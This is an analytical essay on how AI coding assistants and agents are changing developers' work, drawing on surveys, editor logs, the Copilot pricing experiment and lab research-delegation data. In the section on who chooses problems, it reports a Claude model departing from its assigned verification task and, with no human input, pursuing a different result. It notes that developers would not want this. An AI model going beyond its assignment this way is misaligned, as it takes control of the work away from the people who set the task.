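The mix of sessions changed quickly, with fixing falling from 33% to 19%, operating software rising from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together rising from about 10% to 20%. Fixing may have fallen because developers took debugging back, because agents left fewer faults, or because people found other uses for the agents. The rise in operating software is more relevant to tedious work, because it includes much of the toil that Microsoft's developers had wanted to hand off.

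Anthropic also found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, including which files to change and which commands to run.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, classifies each prompt instead of the whole session. The most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour. Operations in git, the system that records and combines changes to a program, made up 13%. Debugging and writing new code made up 12% each, and refactoring and tests were less common. Almost a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories.

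Even so, many developers delegate cautiously. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with developers who use agents. When they worked on business software that customers relied on, they usually delegated only small, clearly defined tasks that took an agent about a minute or less. They let agents run longer on prototypes, in one case for 20 to 25 minutes, and power users also allowed longer runs.

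### What developers have handed over and what they have kept

The JetBrains survey and the records of Claude Code sessions both suggest that developers have largely handed over the typing of code to AI assistants. This includes boilerplate, but also code they would have enjoyed writing. They have also handed over much of the work of looking things up. Vukovic and colleagues report that over 65% of respondents to an IBM survey in May 2025 had previously relied on Google Search for help they now got from assistants. Developers also now routinely ask agents to explain code and run git commands.

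It is harder to tell how much developers have handed over tests and documentation, the tasks they most wanted to give away. In early 2025, METR had agents attempt some of the tasks from the first trial by themselves. The agents often got the main function working but left out documentation and important tests and broke the project's formatting rules, so a person still had to do that tedious work. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The low share of testing sessions in 2026 probably understates how many tests agents write, because they often write tests while building a feature, and Anthropic counted those sessions as building. Anthropic also excluded unattended automatic runs, where companies may put their most repetitive work.

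Developers and agents share the work of debugging and running software. People give agents a great deal of both, and a growing proportion of sessions is spent operating software. But evidence from live business systems indicates that developers supervise agents closely, so they have handed over many of the steps while staying involved in the task.

There is little sign that developers have handed meetings, compliance or customer support over to AI assistants, partly because nobody has measured it well. Anthropic has no category for any of the three, and METR's first trial covered only programming. The preferences developers stated in surveys suggest that they have kept most of this work.

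AI assistants are starting to take over some of the paperwork around these tasks. Developers in the 2026 interviews used agents to draft documents setting out what a product should do, and more Claude Code sessions now end in a written document or a presentation. But the best models still fall short on general office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

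Work that an assistant doesn't speed up limits how much time it can save. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and the amount of work stays the same, the coding takes one hour and the meetings still take four.

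## Does AI leave the interesting problems to people?

Anthropic's staff reported that they would have enjoyed doing more than half of their Claude-assisted work themselves, so developers have already handed over some interesting work. They did so by choice, though, and those who want to keep their craft can take it back. For AI assistants to leave developers the interesting problems even when a deadline favours the quickest method, those problems must be ones that AI does badly. Whatever makes a task interesting to a person must therefore also make it hard for a model.

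### Why AI might stop at the dull part

Language models learn to program in two ways, and both seem to favour routine code. They first learn from existing text and code, in which a login form or a database query appears many thousands of times with small changes. The right design for one company's billing system does not appear there, because it depends on facts that people often don't write down, such as which customers will complain, who will maintain the system and why the last one failed. Microsoft's developers wanted less help with system design for this reason.

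Models then improve through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can score each attempt, for instance by running tests. In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Paxton (2026) argues that only a minority of the problems that need solving have such clear objectives. Paxton splits engineering into execution, judgement (which problems are worth solving and how to frame them) and taste (what counts as good). Paxton expects agents to take over execution completely, but to need help with judgement and to struggle with taste. People would then spend their time deciding what to build and how it fits together, which Paxton calls "the fun part of software".

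### Why it might not

Paxton also suggests assuming that AI can solve any problem a person can describe perfectly. Many of the problems programmers enjoy are very well specified. A puzzle about the shortest route through a maze can be stated precisely, and a computer can test a proposed answer in seconds. Mathematical proofs are similar, because a reader can check each step without knowing how anyone found the proof.

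Much dull work, such as setting up a development environment, lacks these advantages. Database access, for instance, needs a colleague's approval. An agent may run every command correctly and still not finish, because it needs information that nobody has written down. If AI's success depends on how clearly a task is specified, AI could take some of the most interesting problems and leave people to chase approvals.

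### Contests, algorithms and proofs

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives teams of university students five hours to solve about a dozen hard problems, and a program checks each submission against hidden test cases. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Students practise for years for this contest, largely for the challenge, so its problems are a fair example of interesting work. However, they don't represent paid work well, as Paxton says of programming puzzles in general, and the people who set the contest problems already know the answers.

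In 2026 an internal Anthropic model, a version of Claude, discovered the central algorithm in a paper that settled two open questions in computer science. The questions concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and about n³ steps for a network of n points. Decades of research had improved on them only slightly, so theorists adopted the hypotheses that no substantially faster methods exist and used them to argue that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

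Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into the same task, computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin grids of numbers. Fast methods for multiplying such grids compute every entry. Claude's algorithm builds on a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks one multiplication into smaller and smaller ones, and it skips all branches that don't contribute to any selected entry. Most of the analysis goes into showing that the selected entries share enough branches for this to save computation. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

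The result has no practical use yet. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the new method's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that reduction. But specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and a model made the advance they were looking for.

Computers can also check this kind of work. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished their paper, Anthropic used a model to certify the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Checking matters because models still make mistakes. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument.

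### Choosing experiments

Proving a stated theorem is execution in Paxton's sense, because the goal is fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to judgement, namely deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. Its eight open-ended tasks came from AI research and included selecting training data and training language models. To separate judgement from coding skill, the person or model under test only described experiments, and the same coding agent always wrote and ran them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

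For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt set the standard. A model that reached the expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 would get a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

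Every task came with a fast, reliable measure of progress, which researchers seldom have, and this probably explains some of Opus 5.5's lead. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that fall was not statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the scoring rule, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

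The experts were also better at recognising chance results. The strongest ones measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Supporters of the claim might take more comfort from this, but none of the experts' submissions contained one either. About 20% of the experts' submissions followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered one. On these tasks, the experts' work consisted mostly of combining known ideas well, and Opus 5.5 needed less computing to match it.

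### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers gave to agents, rather than the preset tasks used in contests and benchmarks. In October 2026, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

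Success depended heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. The rate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

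Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents that do well at checking training runs but stumble on core software engineering. This contrast is the best recent evidence that AI takes over the dull work but not the interesting work. Watching a training run resembles the operations work that Microsoft's developers identified with least. Serving code has to be fast and reliable for many users at once, so writing it involves the design and optimisation that developers tend to see as their own.

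The figures describe only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they kept the hardest serving work for themselves, agents would do worse than 25% on serving work as a whole. The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the overall improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The time a person would have needed for each task is OpenAI's estimate.

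Claude has begun to take on larger pieces of work at Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Agents have had more trouble with longer chains of work. The research institute Ai2 (2026) had agents turn a research idea into working code and a written report. The best agent in spring 2026 often completed 60 to 70% of the steps, but it finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. Newer models may do better. While agents keep missing steps, people have to find and fix them, whether or not that work is interesting.

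### Interesting and difficult are different things

Some tasks fall in the top right and bottom left cells of this table, which would be empty if AI took over only the dull work.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tedious** | Monitoring training runs: OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time in October 2026 | Bringing a change up to a project's standards for tests, documentation and formatting: an early-2025 agent often failed in METR (2025) |
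| **Interesting** | Contest problems: OpenAI's system solved all 12 at the 2025 final | Writing the code that serves models: OpenAI's agents succeeded 25% of the time in October 2026 |

The evidence is weakest for the top right cell. METR's agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' tests on only 38% of the issues it was given. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that this task may now belong in a cell to the left. Dull work that depends on undocumented systems or other people's approval would probably be a better example, but few studies have directly measured how well agents do it.

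The labels "tedious" and "interesting" are also partly guesses. Nobody asked OpenAI's researchers whether they liked watching training runs, and some developers enjoy writing documentation. Still, the contest result shows that a problem can be absorbing for people and easy for AI. How well people can specify a task and check the answer predicts AI's success better than how interesting the task is. This suggests that a developer who loves algorithm puzzles has more to lose than one who loves working out what a confused customer needs.

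### Choosing the problem and answering for the result

Supporters of the claim can accept all this and reply that people still choose the problems and are responsible for the results. On this view, solving problems was only one interesting part of the job, and the others remain.

Usage records partly support the point about choosing. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made most of the planning decisions. Users who knew more about a task's subject succeeded more often, although experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Knowing what to ask for still helps, but the useful knowledge need not be a programmer's. Success meant that users achieved what they set out to do, so the study did not measure who chose better goals.

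TasteVal does not test this either, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. Anthropic came closer with a test using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, when guessing would give 50%. People were therefore still better judges of research ideas in mid-2026, but the ideas in this test came from Claude Opus 4.6.

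OpenAI's researchers also defended their role as the source of ideas, but with less certainty than before. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

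The 3SUM result fits this reply less well. An Anthropic employee was using Claude to investigate open problems in cryptography, and one task was to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found the algorithm that makes the problem easier, generating 16 million tokens (pieces of text) in a single session with no human input. A person had chosen the field, but the model reached the important result by departing from its assignment. This is one case, and most developers would not want an agent to treat its instructions so loosely, but it shows that a model can find a good problem as well as solve one.

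There is stronger evidence that people are still responsible for the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for the paper, and on GitHub a person must approve an agent's change if the project requires review. The two theorists also had interesting work left to do. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, developed a version that can look up single entries on request, and used it to refute three more conjectures.

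Few people responsible for AI's work will get this much out of it. A developer can be responsible for a change without having solved anything. Paxton thinks it is increasingly a waste of time for a person to check every line, and would have agents review the code while someone reads their report and judges whether the change was worth making. Paxton also expects AI to write more and more of the design documents, which were supposed to be left to developers.

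How fast AI's judgement is improving depends on the measure. In TasteVal, the computing efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months throughout. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

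## Where does the time saved go?

The claim's third link is that developers spend the time AI saves them on interesting work. Whether they can do so depends first on how many hours AI saves.

### How many hours there are to spend

If a task takes up a share s of the week and an assistant makes it k times faster, the assistant saves s(1 − 1/k) of the week. The Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed in 2024 spent about 11% of their week coding new features. An assistant that doubled their speed at this would have saved them about 5.5% of the week, or 2.2 hours in 40. Even if the code had appeared instantly, they would have saved only about 4.4 hours.

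Agents can speed up more of the week. Microsoft estimated in 2026 that developers spend 25% to 30% of their day on code, including testing and debugging. The table uses 30%.

| Work the assistant speeds up | Hours saved if twice as fast | If four times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code (11% of the week) | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| New code, testing and debugging (30%) | 6 | 9 | 12 |

AI tools don't always save time. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. A developer who slowed down that much on all their new code would lose about 50 minutes a week.

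The developers in Kumar and colleagues' survey wanted to raise coding from about 11% of the week to 20%, and system design from 6% to 15%. These increases would take another 18% of the week, or 7.2 hours. Even if coding new features had taken no time, the hours saved would not have been enough.

The formula also assumes that developers write the same amount of code as before. If they write q times as much, the saving is s(1 − q/k). A developer who codes twice as fast and writes 50% more code saves 1.1 hours a week instead of 2.2. At that speed, writing twice as much code saves nothing, and writing three times as much takes longer than before. Chen and Stratton estimated that companies that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code, so developers probably spent some of the time saved on producing more code. Those who wanted more time for coding may have welcomed that, at least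 if they were still writing the code themselves.

### Free Copilot for open-source maintainers

The best evidence that developers move towards work they prefer comes from a GitHub pricing decision. When GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, it charged most users $10 a month but gave the tool free to maintainers of popular open-source projects. It ranked the projects by a secret formula, and maintainers qualified if their highest-ranked project was above a cutoff. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues used that cutoff as a natural experiment in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024). Two of the five researchers worked for Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

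Maintainers could not see the ranking, so they could not push themselves over the cutoff, and those just inside it should resemble those just outside in everything except free access. If their behaviour jumps at the cutoff, the cause is probably Copilot. The researchers fitted a line to the activity of developers on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. They excluded anyone who had already used Copilot during its free preview.

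The full dataset has weekly records for 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. The main estimates use about 5,500 developers within 100 places of the cutoff during the first year. Hoffmann and colleagues sorted these developers' logged GitHub actions into coding and project management. Coding meant starting or copying a project, uploading code, or submitting a pull request. Project management meant reviewing other people's pull requests and handling issues, for example by labelling, assigning or closing them.

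In the April 2025 version of the paper, coding made up about 43% of a developer's logged activity without free access, and project management about 40%. Free access raised coding's share by 5.4 percentage points and cut project management's by 10.0. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a summary of the research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives these changes as 5.4% and 10%. MIT Sloan reports the same fall in project management as 24.9%, since ten points is about a quarter of 40%.

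Developers with free access also worked more by themselves. They uploaded more code directly to projects, reviewed fewer pull requests and asked others for fewer reviews. They worked alongside about 17 fewer people, compared with a typical 22 or so without free access, though the drop was smaller when the researchers allowed for differences between developers. They also explored more, taking part in about 15 more projects that were new to them and encountering about a fifth more programming languages. People with newer GitHub accounts changed their habits most. Coding's share rose by 11 points for them and 2.5 points for those with older accounts.

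Hoffmann and colleagues think Copilot answered questions that developers would otherwise have asked each other on a project's issue page, so maintainers had fewer requests. In an earlier survey, open-source developers said they preferred writing code to managerial work such as security and documentation. On this reading, Copilot removed some of the work they liked least, and they spent the time on work they liked more.

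### Why cheaper coding can go either way

The researchers had not predicted the fall in project management. In their economic model, a developer divides a fixed capacity for work between coding and project management in whatever way gives the most satisfaction. With AI, each unit of coding uses less of that capacity, so the developer always produces more code. The effect on project management depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

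Take a developer who spends half of their capacity on each kind of work, and suppose AI halves the cost of coding. The model gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capacity spent on project management afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 (one can easily replace the other) | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 (each needs the other) | 59% |

In the last row, the developer writes about two-thirds more code but spends less of the week writing it, because every addition brings issues to sort and changes to review. The fall among open-source maintainers suggests that their elasticity was above 1. A company's developers may be closer to the last row if each new feature needs documents, approvals and a meeting. The model also assumes that workers choose how to divide their time, which is truer of volunteers than of employees.

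### How much weight the Copilot experiment can bear

Hoffmann and colleagues checked their result in several other ways. The direction never changed, but the size did.

| Comparison | Coding's share (points) | Project management's share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers up to 100 places from the cutoff | +5.4 | −10.0 |
| The same, allowing for account age, followers and similar differences | +4.1 | −8.9 |
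| Only developers within 35 to 38 places | +2.3 | −5.1 |
| Change from the year before free access to the year after | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Students, who also got Copilot free, against other users | +1.0 | −1.3 |

The largest estimates are hard to believe because free access raised the proportion of developers who tried Copilot at least once in the first year only from about 10% to 16%. If those six extra users in every hundred had caused the whole ten-point fall in project management's share of activity, their own share would have had to fall by more than 160 points, which is impossible from a starting level of about 40%. Hoffmann and colleagues say they probably missed some use because they could not see licences bought by employers. But employers could buy licences for developers on both sides of the cutoff, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. Copilot users may also have changed how their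 collaborators worked, or the two groups may have differed in some way the researchers did not detect. The size of the shift is therefore less certain than its direction.

The effect also shrank. Coding's share peaked at about 10% above its starting level in the third quarter after launch, then settled at about 2.5% above it. Project management's share was 27% below its starting level at the peak of the effect and about 8% below it later. The lasting changes are roughly one percentage point for coding and three for project management. GitHub reassessed who qualified after a year, which may be part of why the effect shrank.

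Another limitation is that the researchers counted actions, not hours. Uploading a one-line fix counts the same as spending an afternoon reviewing someone's pull request, so a developer who starts saving work in smaller steps will appear to code more. Not all of the ten points went to coding, either. A similar share went to other activity on GitHub, mostly starring, which bookmarks a project. Starring may be a sign of curiosity, but it is hardly the creative work supporters of the claim have in mind.

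Coding is not always interesting. In the figures, designing a new feature and uploading boilerplate both count as coding. Part of the drop in project management was a drop in code review, which Microsoft's developers as a group had wanted to do slightly more of. The rise in new projects and languages is better evidence of interesting work than the rise in coding.

The result may also not carry over to paid jobs. Volunteers choose what to work on, so a maintainer who saves an hour can spend it on anything. The researchers tested this by separating out developers who used a company email address. For them, free access raised coding's share by 6.8 points and cut project management's by 9.5. For everyone else, it raised coding's share by 5.9 points and cut project management's by 11.8. This suggests the shift doesn't depend on being unpaid. But a company address doesn't show whether the employer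 decides what a developer does next. All of these developers were also working on public projects, and the researchers estimate that about half of highly active programmers' work happens in private ones.

The tool has also changed since then. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot only completed code, and it had no chat feature for most of the first year. Developers had to write code to benefit from it, so it made coding more attractive relative to other work. An agent writes code while the developer does something else, so it may reduce the time a developer spends on code even if predictive text would have increased it.

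### More maintenance than new features

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) examines what open-source developers produced with Copilot. Early Copilot supported some programming languages, such as Python and Rust, but not others, such as R and Haskell. The researchers compared how activity changed in projects written in supported and unsupported languages, using the unsupported group to estimate what would have happened without Copilot.

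Projects in the languages Copilot supported received more contributions, but the increase was larger for maintenance and refinements to existing features than for new features. The gap widened after Copilot's underlying model was improved in June 2022. The researchers could not see which contributors were using Copilot, so other differences between the language communities may have affected the result.

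This doesn't necessarily contradict Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers explored more, because a developer can join a new project and contribute a small repair. But if most of the extra output is maintenance, the time saved has gone largely to work that assistants were supposed to take over. Some of it may be work that people had wanted to do for years, and developers disagree about whether maintenance is dull. Half of the Microsoft developers who wrote about development in 2025 wanted AI to take over the upkeep of old code, so more of it would not be a reward for many of them.

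### Less time on valued work

Results from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys technology workers every year, are worse for the claim. *How gen AI affects the value of development work* (Storer, 2024) reported that developers who used AI more felt more productive and less burned out, were more satisfied with their jobs and spent more time absorbed in their work. But they spent less time on work they considered valuable, and just as much on toil as other developers. DORA (2024) called the drop in valuable work "a curious finding".

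DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) argues that a good explanation must cover both the gains and the loss, and proposes one known as the vacuum hypothesis. As OpsLevel, a software company, summarises it, AI helps developers finish their valuable work faster, but other kinds of work fill the time they save.

A developer could feel more productive with AI and still spend less time on the work that matters to them. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on valued work, such as writing features, and 20 hours on everything else. If AI doubles the speed of the valued work and does nothing for the rest, the same features take 10 hours. If the developer uses the other 10 hours for more features, valued work stays at half of the week. If support requests and meetings fill those hours, it falls to a quarter, even though the developer has finished the same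 features as before.

DORA relied on people's own reports, collected at one time, so it cannot tell whether AI changed the work or whether people in certain jobs took up AI more readily. Developers with plenty of repetitive work, for instance, may have had more reason to use it. Valuable work is also not the same as interesting work, since a developer may consider a dull security fix valuable.

The finding also describes the tools of 2024, and at least one of DORA's results has changed since then. In 2024, heavier use of AI was associated with slower software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, no longer found that link, although AI use was still associated with less stable releases, as TechTarget (2025) reported. The link between AI use and valuable work may not have lasted either, so it is weak grounds for a prediction.

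### What the editors recorded

Surveys depend on what people notice about their own days. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used anonymous logs of what developers did in JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to October 2024. JetBrains supplied the logs and employs most of the researchers. They compared 400 people who had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who had never used it. The logs contained about 152 million events.

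The table shows how much each measure rose or fell, on average, with every month that passed.

| Action in the editor | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +8 |
| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.5 |

In the logs, AI users typed more, deleted more and switched windows more often as time went on, and they did not move away from their editors towards design or other work. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 56% of 62 professionals who used AI tools said the tools had reduced the time they spent coding, and 15% said the tools had increased it. The survey and the logs may both be right, because they cover different people and measure different things, and someone can type more characters in less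 time. But the logs offer no sign that developers were typing less, as they probably would have if they had moved from writing code to designing systems.

More window switching also suggests that the working day had become more broken up. The logs do not show whether a developer left the editor to consult a chatbot, read documentation or answer a message. In the survey, however, over half said their switching had not changed, and the rest split almost evenly between more and less.

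The logs cannot show that AI caused any of this. People who adopt a new tool and use it every month may already have been getting busier, and those who never used the JetBrains assistant may have used ChatGPT or Copilot instead. The logs also end before coding agents became common. Heavy users of agents might now type much less, since some of them rarely write code by hand.

### What Microsoft's developers could newly do

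The most recent evidence comes from the period of AI agents. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before. They invited 4,000 people and analysed written answers from 331, using language models to sort them, as in *To Copilot and Beyond*. One researcher sorted 50 of the answers again without seeing the models' choices, and mostly agreed with them.

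| What developers described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The same work, done faster | 45% |
| Work that had been out of reach | 36.9% |
| New kinds of work that exist because of AI | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

When developers were asked what new abilities AI had given them, they most often said they could do the same work faster. One wrote, "I could do everything I currently do without AI". Others described finishing two large pull requests in a day, or understanding an unfamiliar program in half an hour instead of days.

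Some of the developers described what the claim predicts. One said that faster reading left more time for design decisions and "higher-value engineering problems". Others used the time to do more of the same kind of work. A developer who used to do one thing at a time now worked on two or three while waiting for the AI to answer, and another gave tasks to an agent before going into meetings. A third wrote that individual tasks might be no quicker, but that "more work lands in that timeframe". In terms of the formula, these developers were raising q as fast as k.

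The work that developers had been unable to do before looks more like the interesting work that the claim predicts. About two-thirds of these answers, or 24.2% of the total, described tasks for which the developer had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity. A developer who had only worked on the server side of a product could now build the part that users see. Others could analyse data without depending on a specialist. Trying out ideas had also become easier. One developer now checked three or four approaches to a problem before choosing, instead of settling on the first that seemed plausible.

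The remaining third, or 12.7% of the total, had known how to do the work but had never found it worth the time. Developers mentioned small features that had waited for months, repairs to old code and tools for their own use. Anthropic's staff had similarly estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. Some of this work, such as building a tool for oneself, may be a pleasure, but clearing a backlog may be a chore that people had been avoiding.

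When people report large time savings from AI, some of the hours are ones they would never have spent. One Microsoft developer had to make tedious updates through websites that offered no way to automate them. With AI, the developer took an hour to write a script that replaced 80 hours of manual work. Without AI, the developer would not have spent those 80 hours, or the 30 it would have taken to write the script by hand. The updates had some value to the company, but they added an hour to the developer's week and freed no time for other work.

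The smallest group described work that did not exist before, such as directing agents, writing the instructions and tests that guide them, and building tools for them to use. Some described design work, including systems in which several agents plan, write and criticise each other's code. Others described testing and reviewing what agents had produced, which took up most of one developer's day.

These percentages are shares of answers, so they do not mean that 45% of the time saved goes to more of the same work. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and nine in ten of those who did said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit. People who had gained nothing from it had little reason to answer an optional question about new abilities. Developers also misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial showed. The survey is better evidence of the different ways people use saved time than of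 how common each one is.

### Who decides

An open-source maintainer decides alone what to do with a free hour. A developer at a company shares that decision with managers who set deadlines and priorities, colleagues who need answers, and customers who report faults. A manager may respond to a faster team by assigning it more features, which leaves the developer no spare time even if each feature takes less time to build.

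Developers have most control over small gaps, such as the minutes while an agent runs, but these gaps are poorly suited to interesting work. A saving of 2.2 hours a week is about 26 minutes a day, often in pieces. That is enough time to answer messages or start another agent, but perhaps too little to design a system, which usually takes longer stretches of attention. The developers who filled their waiting time with two or three more tasks chose sensibly, but this does not free an afternoon for a hard problem.

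Evidence from other office work suggests that individuals can rearrange only part of their week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied workers who gained access to a generative AI tool. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%, and finished documents somewhat faster. The time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. The workers changed the habits they controlled, but not those that needed other people's agreement.

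Companies can change the shared parts of the week, but most have been slow to do it. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) concluded that open-source developers had reorganised their work around AI, while traditional companies often changed little even when individuals became more productive. Google Cloud (2025), announcing that year's DORA findings, likewise said that the greatest returns come from clear workflows, good internal systems and well-aligned teams, not from the tools. Google sells such tools, so it had no obvious motive to play down their importance.

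A company that wants its developers to do more interesting work could cut meetings, protect time for design or let people choose part of their own workload. Another company could use all the time saved to produce more.

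## Do the assistants create tedious work of their own?

Assistants can write code in minutes, but they do not help people read it any faster. Somebody still has to work out what a change does, test it, fix what is wrong and fit it into a program that other people are changing at the same time. Slow writing used to limit how many changes needed checking. When assistants write code quickly, changes pile up and checking limits how fast the work gets done.

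Activity records show the pile-up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Predictive text raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Gains at later steps were much smaller. Quartz (2026) reports that with the middle generation of tools, developers wrote 741% more lines of code but submitted only 65% more code for review and published 20% more releases.

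Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps in between, since a team with too few people to check its code gains little from producing more. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. At that value, halving the cost of AI work relative to human work raises the amount of AI work per unit of human work by only about 19%.

When a developer saves time by using an assistant, a colleague often has to make sense of the resulting pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that an author leaves out and a reviewer has to supply. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Many invitations went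 to people in projects where agents were already active, so the figures probably overstate the increase for programmers in general.

### From creating to checking

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025 to see how their work changed. All the respondents already used AI assistants. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. They rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). The table gives the averages for the 88 people who rated every task both times.

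| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

In the second questionnaire, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Individuals' answers about any single task did not change significantly over the six months. Vella and Blincoe then grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Neither group's average changed significantly, but the gap between them widened significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53 points in favour of verification.

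This is a shift in the balance of the work rather than a rise in checking. Verification averaged 2.92 in April 2025, just under "about the same", so people felt they spent slightly less time on it than they would have without AI. Only reviewing rose above the midpoint, and 69% said AI had reduced their total time on the six tasks.

Vella and Blincoe had expected more people to report extra testing and review. They suspect that engineers do a lot of checking without calling it that. An engineer who glances at a suggestion, rejects it and rewords the request has judged code, but is unlikely to report that as code review.

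### Supervisory engineering work

They call this missing category supervisory engineering work, and it has three parts:

- **Directing:** stating what is wanted, supplying background and trying again when the result misses.
- **Evaluating:** reading the output and deciding what to accept, change or reject.
- **Correcting:** fixing errors and fitting the output into the existing program.

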